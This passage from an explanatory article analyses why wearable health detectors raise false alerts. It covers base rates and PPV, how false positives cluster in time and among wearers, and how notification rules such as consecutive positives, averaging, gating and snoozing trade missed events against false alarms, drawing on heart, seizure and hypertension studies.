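The analysis assumed that the feature works equally well at all ages, which is probably not quite true. In the FDA (2025) summary, the feature's sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and its specificity was 1.09 times as high, after adjustment for other characteristics. If about a quarter of the participants were 60 or over, the likelihood ratio would be near 4 for them and near 6 for everyone younger. The PPV would then be about 76% at age 60 and over and about 50% under 30. The gap in PPV between the age groups would narrow, but most of it would remain.

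These figures describe a single 30-day period, and specificity was lower, at 86.4%, when Apple followed people through six such periods over two years.

A more accurate classifier can have a lower PPV if the condition it detects is rarer. The FDA summary compares Apple's feature with Viz HCM, software that checks hospital ECGs for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Viz HCM has better sensitivity (68.4%) and much better specificity (99.1%), but its PPV is only 13.7% because about 0.2% of the people it is meant for have the condition.

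The base rate also depends on what counts as one decision. A wearer might have a single one-minute event every 30 days. If the detector in the running example classifies every second, the base rate is 0.002% and the PPV is about 0.02%. If a detector with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity classifies each day instead, the base rate is one in 30 and the PPV is 24%.

PPV can also be low when it is calculated per person. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 3,820 people in Japan with high blood pressure used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor is not a wearable, but it sends a similar kind of alert. It reported possible AF at least once to 1,700 people, and doctors who checked the recordings confirmed AF in 220 of them, a PPV of 13%. Participants could take many recordings, and one false report was enough to include someone in the 1,700.

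### When a low PPV is acceptable

A detector with a low PPV isn't necessarily a bad one, because the PPV doesn't measure how valuable an alert is or how many events the detector misses. A smoke alarm that goes off ten times for burnt toast and once for a fire has a PPV of 9%, but most people would still want one.

Let B be the benefit of responding to a true alert, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding to alerts is worthwhile on average if:

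PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

Rearranging this gives a minimum PPV of C / (B + C), so B has to exceed C multiplied by the number of false alerts per true alert. An alert with a PPV of 50% is worthwhile if B is larger than C, but at a PPV of 1%, B has to be more than 99 times C.

The hypertension feature passes this test fairly easily. Lin notes that the alert encourages people to measure their blood pressure at home for a week and then consult a doctor. Even among people under 30, there is only about one false alert for every true one, and a week of home measurements is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding a disease that can cause heart attacks and strokes. Some people will also worry needlessly, which adds to C.

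The feature's more serious weakness is that it never alerts 59% of people with hypertension. A person aged 60 or over who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having hypertension. Cohen told MedTech Dive that the absence of an alert "provides limited reassurance", particularly for older and higher-risk adults. PPV doesn't count these missed cases, and a detector can usually raise its PPV by ignoring all but the most obvious cases.

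The hypoglycaemia forecasts are a harder case. They produced about six false alerts for every true one, so the benefit of a true alert has to outweigh the harm of about six false ones. Alkhateeb and colleagues favoured sensitivity because a missed episode is more dangerous than a false alarm. That is true, but they also say that the forecasts would supplement the glucose sensor's existing alarms, which may still catch an episode that the network misses. B is therefore only the value of being warned earlier.

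A false alert may also do more harm than it seems to. The forecast covers the next hour, so a normal glucose reading now doesn't show that the alert is false. One suggested response is to eat, and eating during the day in Ramadan breaks the fast.

The average PPV can also hide alerts that are not worth sending. At a threshold of 0.58, what appears to be the same network caught 69% of hypoglycaemic hours with a PPV of 0.195, or about 472 alerts. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 added about 246 alerts, of which only about ten were true. The extra alerts had a PPV of around 4%, hardly better than alerting at random, since 3.7% of the test hours were hypoglycaemic. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about ten true alerts. But the condition has to hold for the least certain alerts a device sends as well as for the average one, and here each additional true alert came with about 24 false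 ones.

The condition also assumes that C is fixed, so that the hundredth false alert of the day is no more burdensome than the first, and that people keep responding. Both assumptions fail when false alerts are frequent enough. If every flag in the running example reached the wearer and took ten seconds to check, the false ones alone would take 24 hours a day.

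## Why false positives come in clusters

The running example's 8,640 false labels a day could be spread evenly, or nearly all of them could come in a few hours. Real detectors are usually closer to the second pattern, because whatever causes a false label in one segment tends to last into the next ones. In some wearers the cause lasts for months.

### What spoils many segments at once

Movement is the most obvious cause. Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, tested a wristband that detects convulsive seizures from movement and from the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. In hospital epilepsy units, 152 patients wore it for a total of 10,296 hours, and it raised 357 false alarms. None of these occurred during the 3,995 hours that patients spent at rest, mostly asleep. About 139 would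 have if the false alarms had been spread evenly over time.

*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* lists tooth brushing, cycling and preparing food as ordinary activities that can set off such a device. The wristband classified a ten-second segment every 2.5 seconds, so two minutes of brushing covers about 48 segments, all with much the same motion.

False alarms also bunch at certain times of day. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* (Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) analyses alarms from an armband that 65 children with epilepsy wore overnight. Between 7 p.m. and 9 a.m. the armband raised 2,134 false alarms, and 30% of them came in the last three hours, when children were waking up, compared with the 21% expected from an even spread. It raised about 1.5 false alarms for every true one between 9 and 10 p.m., and about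 seven between 8 and 9 a.m. The researchers had video but no EEG, so some of the "false" alarms may have been minor seizures.

Other disturbances come from the body. Ding and colleagues show that one healthy young person's pulse wave changed shape substantially within 20 minutes during recovery from a hard workout. A classifier that misreads the altered shape could be wrong for much of that time, even if the wearer is sitting still.

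Harmless irregular heartbeats are a particular problem for AF detectors. Premature beats, for example, arrive early and make the intervals between pulses uneven, as AF does. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) reports on stroke survivors who wore a smartwatch and an ECG patch for 14 days. Of 35 false AF alerts, 19 came from a noisy pulse signal during a normal rhythm and 11 from other irregular rhythms, such as premature beats. The ECG data for the other five were corrupted.

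In *Photoplethysmography-based atrial fibrillation detection*, a smartwatch reported AF in 43% of stroke patients over 28 days, about three times the share earlier studies found with prolonged monitoring. The patients also wore a portable ECG recorder for the first 48 hours, and it showed noise or premature beats during episodes the watch labelled AF.

### A model of false runs

A two-state Markov model is a simple way to describe this clustering. For a wearer without events, the model switches between a false positive and a correct negative, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Its two parameters are the false positive rate *a* and the correlation *r* between the labels of neighbouring segments. An *r* of 0 means that errors are independent, and an *r* close to 1 means that neighbouring labels nearly always match.

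After a false positive, the next label is also false with probability a + r(1 − a). After a correct label, the next one is false with probability a(1 − r). A false run, meaning an unbroken series of false positives, starts whenever a false label follows a correct one. Since a share 1 − a of the labels are correct:

false runs per segment = a(1 − a)(1 − r)

Each run ends at the next segment with probability (1 − a)(1 − r), so:

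mean run length in segments = 1 / ((1 − a)(1 − r))

Multiplying the two gives *a* for any *r*, so correlation changes how false labels are grouped but not how many there are. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with 360 false labels an hour in every row.

| Correlation r | Chance that a false label follows a false label | False runs per hour | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|---|
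| 0 | 10% | 324 | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.5 | 55% | 162 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 91% | 32 | 11 seconds |
| 0.99 | 99.1% | 3.2 | 111 seconds |

With r = 0.9, the wearer gets a tenth as many separate interruptions as with independent errors. That is still one every two minutes, so clustering alone would not make this detector tolerable. Clustering also weakens notification rules that wait for several positives in a row, because one false positive makes the next one likely.

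Overlap between segments can produce much of this correlation. If each score were the average of random noise over a ten-second segment, a one-second stride would mean that neighbours share nine-tenths of their signal, so their scores would have a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are normally distributed and the detector flags the top 10%, the labels would have a correlation of about 0.65. That would leave roughly 110 runs an hour, without counting the effect of any lasting disturbance such as movement.

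In this model, separate interruptions increase more slowly than false labels as predictions become more frequent, which qualifies the earlier arithmetic about prediction frequency. Suppose disturbances last long enough that *r* = 0.9 at a one-second stride. Halving the stride to half a second raises *r* to about 0.95, because neighbouring segments are closer in time. False labels double to 720 an hour, but false runs rise only from 32 to 33. With a 30-second stride, *r* is about 0.04, and 12 false labels form about ten runs. Going from a 30-second to a one-second stride multiplies false labels by 30 but separate interruptions by only about three.

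The fall detectors give a rough idea of how *r* varies in practice. Aderinola and colleagues calculated that the ratio of false segment labels to false alarms was 1.09 for QUANT, 2.86 for another classifier, MiniRocket, and 6.07 for ResNet. If those ratios were mean run lengths, *r* would be about 0.08, 0.65 and 0.84. All the classifiers processed the same recordings, so clustering depends partly on the classifier.

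These values are probably too high, because the scoring itself grouped some errors. A positive label marks its whole segment and nearby positive stretches merge, so two false labels from 60-second segments can start almost two minutes apart and still count as one alarm. With 3-second segments, the limit is about one minute. At the segment length that worked best for each classifier, 3 or 10 seconds, the ratios were only 1.00 to 1.78. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for ResNet of 2.5 to 9.9.

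The model's main weakness is using the same *a* and *r* for everyone at all times. All of the seizure wristband's false alarms occurred during activity, so a single false positive rate describes neither activity nor rest. A more realistic model would need a separate *a* for each activity and each wearer.

### Some wearers get most of the false alerts

If false alerts occurred at random among wearers, the number per person would follow a Poisson distribution, and the share of wearers with none would be e^(−m), where *m* is the average number per wearer. The table compares that share with the shares that four studies found.

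Two of the studies concern wearable cardioverter-defibrillators, vests that monitor the heart through electrodes on the skin and can deliver a shock. The vest sounds an alarm first so that a conscious wearer can press a button to prevent the shock. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a Swiss national registry, and *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) covers patients at a Berlin hospital.

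| Study | Wearers | Average false alerts per wearer | Wearers with none | Expected with none if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, AF smartwatch | 80 | 0.44 | 88% | 65% |
| Onorati and colleagues, seizure wristband | 152 | 2.3 | 47% | 10% |
| Dang and colleagues, defibrillator vest | 134 | 22.5 | 42% | about 0% |
| Kovacs and colleagues, defibrillator vest | 456 | 23.4 | 29% | about 0% |

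The last column assumes that everyone wore the device for the same time. Unequal wearing times would raise the expected shares, but are unlikely to raise them as high as the observed ones. The Swiss figures include all alarms, but most were probably false. Of the 2,996 alarms that lasted at least 30 seconds, 3.7% came from a dangerous heart rhythm and 91% were artefacts.

Alarms are spread very unevenly among patients. In the Swiss registry, patients averaged 24.4 alarms a month, but the median was 3, and 49 patients averaged at least one a day. In Berlin, 78 patients had a total of 3,019 false alarms, an average of 38.7 each with a standard deviation of 169.5. At least one patient must have had about 770 or more, at least a quarter of the total, because the largest count can't be smaller than the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. Among the stroke survivors, one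 person received 13 of the 35 false AF alerts, and five people together received at least 25.

Poor electrode contact is one likely reason. Berlin patients with a weaker ECG signal at the start had more artefact alarms. In Switzerland, 28% of patients with three or more alarms a month were obese, compared with 16% of the others, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that looser skin contact and moving tissue may explain this. The Berlin study found no link with obesity. Its smaller sample is a more plausible explanation than the one Dang and colleagues give, which is that their patients had a lower body mass index. Their average was 27.7, higher than the Swiss averages of 25.7 for patients without alarms and 27 for those with at least one.

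A device can also be set up badly for one person. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, each patient's alarm threshold was 5% above the highest value recorded in the first 24 hours. Four of the 17 patients had 65 of the 90 false alarms. Two of those four had skipped the exercise-bike session on the first day, so their thresholds may have been too low. Excluding those two patients lowered the average from 2.5 to 1.66 false alarms a day.

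The false alarms in that study were mostly separate incidents. The researchers counted alarms within five minutes of each other as one, and dropping this rule raised the total only from 90 to 102. The device pauses for 107 heartbeats after each detection, which hides shorter bursts, but patients with many false alarms evidently had them on many occasions. Video showed that 53 of the 90 occurred as patients changed position, moved about, fell asleep, woke, or went to the bathroom. People do these things every day, so a detector that misreads them in a particular patient will keep producing false alarms.

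### Two years of hypertension notifications

Apple's hypertension feature shows that errors can persist over a much longer period. Its specificity was 92.3% over one 30-day window and 86.4% over six separate windows across two years. The second figure comes from the FDA summary and covers 187 people without hypertension. It appears to mean that 86.4% of them received no notification in any of the six windows.

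If errors in each window were independent, the share of people never notified would be 0.923 to the sixth power, or about 62%. If the same people were misread every time, it would stay at 92.3%. The result is much closer to 92.3%. Most people who received a false notification got it in the first month, and new false notifications tended to become rarer after that.

If 7.7% of people received a false notification in the first window, the remaining five windows added only about six percentage points. By a rough calculation, someone who got through the first window without a notification had about a 1.3% chance of a false one in each later window, roughly a sixth of the initial risk.

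The sample is small, with about 25 of the 187 people falsely notified, and the 95% interval for specificity runs from 80.2% to 92.5%. The count is approximate because Apple adjusted the specificity for demographic differences between this group and the main study. Even the bottom of the interval is far above the 62% expected if errors were independent. Independent errors would give 86.4% only if a single window had a specificity of 97.6%, and in the main study it was only 95.3% even among people with normal blood pressure.

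This persistence is likely because the feature averages a month of readings, which cancels most of the momentary noise. The remaining errors probably come from something stable about the person, such as blood pressure just below the limit. In Apple's main study, people with elevated pressure (120 to 129 systolic, with diastolic below 80) made up 24% of those without hypertension but received 53 of the 99 false notifications, and specificity for them was 82.8%. Someone whose systolic pressure averages 127 this month will often have a similar average next month.

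For most wearers, the risk of a false notification does not keep accumulating at the first month's rate. But when the feature misreads someone, another month of data is a weak check because it is likely to contain the same error. A blood pressure cuff is a much better check because it doesn't depend on the watch's PPG signal.

### Averages and sample sizes

The average false alert rate can be far from what most people experience. The seizure wristband averaged 0.83 false alarms a day, which met the study's target of fewer than two. But nearly half of the patients had none, and 15%, or about 23 people, had more than two a day.

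Clustering also means that a large number of segments can contain surprisingly little evidence. In the Markov model, the number of independent segments that would give an equally precise estimate of the false positive rate is:

effective number = number of segments × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.9, an hour of the running example produces 3,600 labels, but they carry only as much information as about 190 independent labels. The standard error of the measured false positive rate is therefore about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent.

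Differences between people limit the effective number of independent segments more strictly. If each person contributes *m* segments and any two segments from the same person have correlation ρ, the effective number is the total number of segments divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 people, 5,000 segments each and a ρ of only 0.05, the 100,000 segments are equivalent to about 400 independent ones. Recording each person for longer would barely increase the effective number, because it cannot exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is also 400 here.

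Onorati and colleagues accounted for this clustering by resampling whole patients instead of single alarms when they calculated the 95% interval for the false alarm rate. Their interval was 0.63 to 1.07 a day. Treating all 357 false alarms as independent would have given about 0.75 to 0.92. The wider interval implies that the 357 alarms provided about as much information as 55 independent ones.

They made a similar correction for sensitivity, because the 66 seizures came from 36 patients. The wristband detected 65 of the seizures, or 98%, and the correction lowered this to 96%. Aziz and colleagues describe an Apple Watch algorithm that, in a smaller study, detected all ten seizures recorded outside hospital, but those seizures came from only three people.

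## Rules that turn many predictions into one notification

A notification rule reduces false alerts by requiring more evidence than a single positive prediction. Collecting that evidence takes time, so every rule delays some true alerts and misses others. How much a rule reduces false alerts depends largely on whether the classifier's errors are independent.

### Several positives in a row

The simplest rule sends an alert only after several positive labels in a row. Suppose the classifier in the running example, which labels a segment every second and wrongly flags 10% of the uneventful ones, must give five positives in a row to trigger an alert. If its errors were independent, the probability that a false run of at least five starts at any given second would be 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or nine in a million. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that would produce about 0.8 false alerts, just under the usual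 limit of one a day for seizure detectors.

If errors are independent, the rule barely impairs detection. At 90% sensitivity, a run of five positive predictions appears on average seven seconds after an event begins, and a one-minute event almost always contains one.

The rule works much less well when errors are clustered. In the Markov model with *r* = 0.9, the detector produces 32 false runs an hour, and 69% of them (0.91⁴) last for at least five segments. The wearer therefore gets about 22 false alerts an hour, or 533 a day. To get back to 0.8 a day, the detector would have to require 74 positives in a row, which is longer than a one-minute event (60 segments).

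| Rule | False alerts a day, independent errors | False alerts a day, r = 0.9 | One-minute events caught, independent errors | One-minute events caught, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at the start of every positive run | 7,776 | 778 | almost all | almost all |
| 5 in a row | 0.8 | 533 | almost all | almost all |
| 30 in a row | 0 | 50 | 17% | 87% |
| 74 in a row | 0 | 0.8 | none | none |
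| 5 in a row, one reading a minute | 0.01 | 0.01 | none | none |

A rule that requires a long unbroken run of positives can miss real events, because one false negative resets the count. Only 17% of one-minute events contain 30 positives in a row if false negatives are independent, but 87% do if false negatives cluster as much as false positives do, because clustered errors interrupt the event in fewer places.

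A "k of n" rule avoids this fragility by allowing some negatives. If the rule requires 24 positives out of 30, the detector catches at least 97% of one-minute events even when misses are independent. The rule is not much better against clustered false positives, though, because 24 false positives in a row also satisfy it. With *r* = 0.9, there would be almost four such runs an hour.

Spacing the readings out works better, as the last row of the table shows. In the Markov model, the correlation between two labels shrinks with every segment between them, so readings a minute apart have a correlation of about 0.002 instead of 0.9. Requiring five positive readings in a row would then produce a false alert about once every two and a half months. The readings take at least four minutes to collect, which hardly matters for an arrhythmia that lasts for hours but makes the method unsuitable for a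 brief event.

Spacing also does nothing about a cause that lasts all day. Someone with frequent premature heartbeats still has them 15 minutes later.

### The rules in three heart studies

Apple, Fitbit and Huawei each ran a very large study of AF detection, and each used a different rule.

| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| Readings | one minute every two hours, then every 15 minutes after an irregular result | five minutes, starting every two and a half minutes | one every ten minutes |
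| Rule | 5 irregular out of 6 within 48 hours | 11 irregular in a row | more than 10 labelled AF within 24 hours |
| Shortest single episode that can trigger an alert | about 60 minutes | 30 minutes | about 100 minutes |
| Reported PPV | 84% | 98.2% | 91.6% |

Apple, Huawei and Fitbit all took readings only at rest, and Apple and Huawei spaced theirs out. Fitbit's segments overlap, but six of the 11 that its rule requires share no signal with one another. Ding and colleagues describe all three rules as heuristics that do not appear to have been carefully optimised.

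Accounts of Apple's rule differ. Apple's 2020 description and *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* both give five irregular readings out of six. Ding and colleagues describe five consecutive irregular readings, while the simulation by Aguilar and colleagues assumed three out of five. The interval between readings also varies, and *Consumer-facing Diagnostic Sensors in a Patient with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* gives it as two to four hours.

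The next table shows that these differences matter more than they seem to. It applies each version to the same readings, assuming 90% sensitivity and specificity for each reading and independent errors.

| Rule | Chance of a false alert if there is no AF | Chance of an alert if AF is present throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.0055% | 89% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| 11 of 11 | one in 100 billion | 31% |

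Allowing one regular reading in six makes a false alert 5.5 times as likely, but it raises detection from 59% to 89%. The 31% for Fitbit's rule understates how well it detects long episodes, which offer many chances to complete a run. At 90% sensitivity, 11 irregular readings in a row would take about an hour to appear on average.

Huawei's rule sends an alert when at least 11 of a day's readings, up to 144 in total, are positive in any order, so its false alert rate depends heavily on the specificity of each reading. If errors were independent and 10% of readings were false positives, a healthy wearer would get an alert on more than four days out of five. At 5%, the wearer would get one on about one day in ten, and at 1%, on less than one day in three million.

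### How well the heart studies' rules worked

Over about four months, Apple notified 0.52% of the participants in its study. Fitbit notified 1% of its participants, or about 0.5% excluding notifications based on data from before they joined.

The PPVs in the table are not directly comparable. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports all three, and describes Apple's 84% as the share of notifications during which a simultaneous ECG showed AF. Participants received an ECG patch only after a first notification, so the 84% applies to repeat notifications, and the PPV of a first notification is probably lower. The same applies to Fitbit's 98.2%. In Huawei's programme, clinicians confirmed suspected cases by clinical evaluation, ECG or 24-hour monitoring, according to *Consumer-Led Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*.

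Apple's figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 76% to 92% according to *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables*. Of the 2,161 people notified, only 450 returned a patch with usable data. AF appeared on 153 of those patches (34%), according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*. The notifications for the other 66% weren't necessarily false, because AF comes and goes and the patches arrived later by post.

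The Apple study also provides some evidence that errors are not independent. Among patch wearers, a single irregular reading matched AF on the ECG 71% of the time, and a full notification did so 84% of the time. The odds therefore rose from about 2.4:1 to 5.3:1. If errors were independent, four further positive readings should have raised the odds far more than twofold. The comparison is loose because people with long episodes contribute many of the single readings, but it suggests that the cause of one false reading often produced others.

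Sensitivity is much harder to establish because the study did not give ECG patches to people without a notification. Ding and colleagues estimate it from a survey at the end of the study. Of the 929 respondents who had been notified, 404 reported a new AF diagnosis, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not. The watch had therefore notified 404 of the 3,474 respondents who reported a new diagnosis, a sensitivity of 11.6%.

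This estimate is weak. The 3,070 are 1% of the respondents without a notification, so a small rate of mistaken answers could account for most of them. If half were mistaken, the sensitivity would be 21%. Some of those who did have AF may have had it only when they weren't wearing the watch. Also, 43% of notified people answered the survey, compared with 70% of the rest, and correcting for that alone would raise the estimate to about 18%.

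Other errors push the estimate up. The survey misses people with undiagnosed AF, who are less likely to have received a notification because notifications send people to a doctor. The 71% that Aguilar and colleagues found in their simulation of patients treated for AF is no better a guide to healthy wearers. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes the sensitivity in different populations as unknown.

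### Averaging over a period

Counting labels treats a segment that barely passed the threshold the same as one that passed it easily. A rule can instead average the segments' scores and apply one threshold to the average.

For Apple's hypertension feature, the watch records 60 seconds of PPG about every two hours while the wearer sits still, and a model gives each recording a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days, and compares the average with a threshold (Apple). Someone awake for 16 hours a day would provide up to about 240 scores a month. If the random errors in those scores were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 15, the square root of 240.

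The 30-day windows do not overlap, so a person whose blood pressure rises just after a window begins waits about a month for a first notification. This delay is minor for a condition that can go unnoticed for years.

The larger drawback is missed cases, which result from Apple's choice of a threshold that favoured specificity. The feature notified 53.7% of people with stage 2 hypertension (an average of at least 135 systolic or 85 diastolic), but only 29.6% of those with the milder stage 1. Averaging more readings can't help people whose typical score is below the threshold, because it only brings their average closer to that typical score.

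Combining readings also reduces the number of unreadable results. In *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm*, the Fitbit recordings came in 143 sets of about five, and a majority vote within each set reduced the unreadable share from 25% of single recordings to 5% of sets. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 97% among readable results, and from 71% to 93% when unreadable results counted as misses, so the vote helped mostly by producing a readable result more often. These patients were in hospital for AF treatment, and voting would help less for someone whose AF came and went between recordings.

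### Thresholds and delays

Hospital monitors often use a simpler rule, sounding an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. Staff can change the limit, or add a delay so that the alarm sounds only if the measurement stays beyond the limit.

Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a 2022 analysis by McGrath and colleagues of more than 150,000 hours of blood oxygen and pulse data from general wards. They calculated how many alarms different settings would have produced.

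| Alarm | Change of limit | Fewer alarms | Further reduction from a 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | from 88% to 80% | 88% | 71% |
| Fast pulse | from 120 to 140 beats a minute | 93% | 80% |
| Slow pulse | from 60 to 50 beats a minute | 95% | 81% |

For blood oxygen, the two changes together would remove about 96.5% of alarms. Alarms of all types came to 4.2 per patient per day with settings meant for general surveillance, 83 with settings for critical care, and 321 with the most sensitive settings.

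A delay applies the "several in a row" rule to a measurement. If alarms end at random, as runs do in the Markov model, a 71% reduction from a 15-second delay implies that the average oxygen alarm lasted about 12 seconds. A delay removes these brief alarms, but it also makes the alarm for a patient in lasting trouble sound 15 seconds later.

Changing the limit is riskier. A patient whose oxygen saturation settles at 85% would trigger an alarm at the first setting but not at the second, however long the reading stayed there. The analysis only counted alarms, so its results don't establish whether the eliminated ones mattered.

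Limits can also differ between patients. Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring*, review hospital studies in which individual limits cut false alarms by 43% and limits specific to a heart procedure cut them by 80%. This works partly because a few patients produce most of the false alarms. In one intensive care study they cite, 2% of patients accounted for 77% of false arrhythmia alarms.

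Limits can also change with the time of day. Shahbakhti and colleagues suggest this for the children's seizure armband, which raised 30% of its false alarms between 6 and 9 a.m., but they warn that real seizures also happen then. By a rough estimate from their hourly ratios, switching the armband off for those three hours would have removed about 640 of its 2,134 false alarms, along with 12% to 18% of its true ones. Raising the threshold in the morning instead would remove fewer of both, but nobody has yet tested this prospectively.

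### Successive gates

A detector can also pass each suspicious stretch of signal through a series of tests, or gates, and alert only if it passes all of them. If the errors of two gates are independent, their false positive rates multiply, and so do their sensitivities. Two such gates, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would together have a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 81%. Adding a gate always loses some events and is worthwhile only if the gate makes different mistakes from the others.

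Dong, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of nocturnal epileptic seizures using a wearable armband*, tested two filters in sequence on 68 patients with major seizures. The armband, NightWatch, measures movement and pulse, and Shahbakhti and colleagues studied the same device in children. The first filter kept any stretch in which movement varied strongly or heart rate rose by more than 10%. This retained 94.0% of the 1,846 seizures while cutting the recordings from 6,304 hours to 1,201. A neural network then classified the remaining stretches.

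The network had a sensitivity of 76.2% and a false alarm rate of 0.165 an hour, or about 1.3 per eight-hour night. If the 76.2% counts only the seizures that reached the network, the two gates together caught about 72% of all seizures.

The PPV of 33.4% that Dong and colleagues reported is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A rate of 0.165 false alarms an hour over all the recordings would give about 1,040 false alarms. There would also be at least 1,300 true alarms, so the PPV would be more than 55%. They averaged each measure over ten rounds of testing, and uneven numbers of seizures between rounds may explain part of the gap.

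The network also doesn't clearly improve on the existing armband. In *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy*, 53 children wore NightWatch at home for a total of 28,173 hours. The median false alarm rate was 0.04 an hour, with individual children ranging from 0 to 0.53, and the median sensitivity was 100%. The comparison is only rough, because the patients were different and a median doesn't reflect the few people with very many false alarms.

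A rule can also suppress alerts based on body position. NightWatch sends no alert when the wearer is no longer lying down. *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection*, an earlier study of children, found that correcting for position brought the children's false alarm rate close to that of adults. Most of the children's false alarms had occurred while they were awake.

### Google's loss-of-pulse detector

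The Pixel Watch 3 combines gates with a check on the wearer. Its software looks for a sudden loss of pulse, the main sign of cardiac arrest, and can call emergency services if the wearer is alone. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe three gates:

1. The pulse signal from the green light drops suddenly while the wearer is still.
2. A machine learning model uses the pulse and movement signals to estimate the probability that the pulse has stopped.
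3. The watch turns on extra lights and light sensors, with different wavelengths and positions, to look for a weak pulse.

The first gate saves battery by using sensors that are usually already running. The third uses new measurements, so its errors should overlap less with those of the first two. The errors can't be fully independent, because all three gates depend on the same watch, and a loose strap could affect them all.

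If a signal passes all three within a short time, the watch checks whether the wearer responds. It first vibrates strongly and shows a message, which the wearer can clear by tapping a button or moving the arm on purpose. If the wearer does neither, a second check-in adds sound. The watch tries to place a call only after 35 seconds without a response.

In one study, the check-ins appeared 16 times and responsive wearers cleared 15 of them. Check-ins are particularly good at screening out false alarms because the wearer's response is evidence independent of the pulse signal. They also suppress few true detections, since someone in cardiac arrest can't respond. However, they delay the call for help. Shah and Sunshine estimate that the chance of survival falls 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, so a 35-second delay would reduce it by about 4–6%. Each check-in is also itself an alert,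 and 15 of them interrupted wearers unnecessarily.

In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the complete system detected 67.23% of simulated cardiac arrests (95% interval 64.32% to 70.05%). About the same share would get through three independent gates if each passed 88% of events. The researchers simulated arrests by cutting off blood flow to the arm with a tourniquet. They had first shown that the resulting pulse signal resembles that of patients whose hearts doctors briefly stopped while testing implanted defibrillators. A real collapse might be harder to detect because the person is falling and the wrist may be badly placed.

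In two other studies of everyday wear, the system placed one unintended emergency call in 21.67 user-years. The running example produces more than one false positive a minute. Even at the watch's much lower rate, a million people wearing it all year would generate about 46,000 unintended calls, or 126 a day, though a rate based on one call is very uncertain. If the 16 check-ins came from the same 21.67 user-years, a million wearers would have generated about 740,000 calls a year without the check-ins.

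There would be far fewer true calls. Shah and Sunshine say that recording hundreds of these events would take millions of person-years, which suggests about a hundred a year among a million wearers. The watch would detect about two-thirds of those, so there would be hundreds of false calls for every true one. The feature could still be worthwhile under the cost-benefit condition given earlier. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does. The watch can summon help but can't begin resuscitation, so it would probably provide only part of that improvement in survival.

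### Silence after an alert

All the rules so far decide whether to send a first alert. Handler and colleagues formalised a rule they call snoozing, in which the system suppresses further alerts for a set time after sending one. They found no earlier description of it for this kind of classifier.

Their worked example has 13 predictions, ten minutes apart, and two events. Without snoozing, the system sends eight alerts, of which two are useful, four are false, and two repeat an earlier warning. With a 40-minute snooze, it sends three alerts, one of them unwanted, and still warns of both events. However, the first correct prediction of the second event falls within the snooze that followed the first event, so the warning comes ten minutes later. If the second event had ended before then, the system would not have warned of it.

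Handler and colleagues also tried snoozing on real blood pressure records, using a model that predicted whether systolic pressure would exceed 140 in the next 24 hours. A 24-hour snooze cut unwanted alarms from 23 to 11, and the model still caught half of the events. Their percentages imply that there were only about five events, so the result illustrates that snoozing can help but doesn't reliably measure how much.

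Snoozing suits clustered errors because it turns a whole burst into one alert, but it is dangerous when the detector still produces false alerts often. Suppose the running example alerted on every positive label and then went silent for an hour. With independent errors, a new false label would set it off about ten seconds after each silence ended. The wearer would get 24 alerts a day instead of thousands, but they would come about hourly whether or not an event was happening. The detector would be silent 99.7% of the time and would alert during fewer than 2% of one-minute events.

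In general, the share of time spent silent is:

silent share = snooze length / (snooze length + average wait for the next alert)

When an alert requires five positive predictions in a row and *r* = 0.9, the next false alert comes on average less than three minutes after a snooze ends, so hour-long snoozes silence the detector 96% of the time. If errors are independent, the average wait is more than a day, and snoozes silence the detector only 3% of the time. Snoozing therefore works best after another rule has made false alerts rare.

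In one variant that Handler and colleagues suggest, the silence ends early if the system makes a new prediction with greater certainty than the one that triggered the alert. This would reduce the danger because a false alert from a borderline signal would not block an alert from a clear one. The protection fails if the false alert had a high score, which strong motion artefacts might cause.

### Filters built from AI agents

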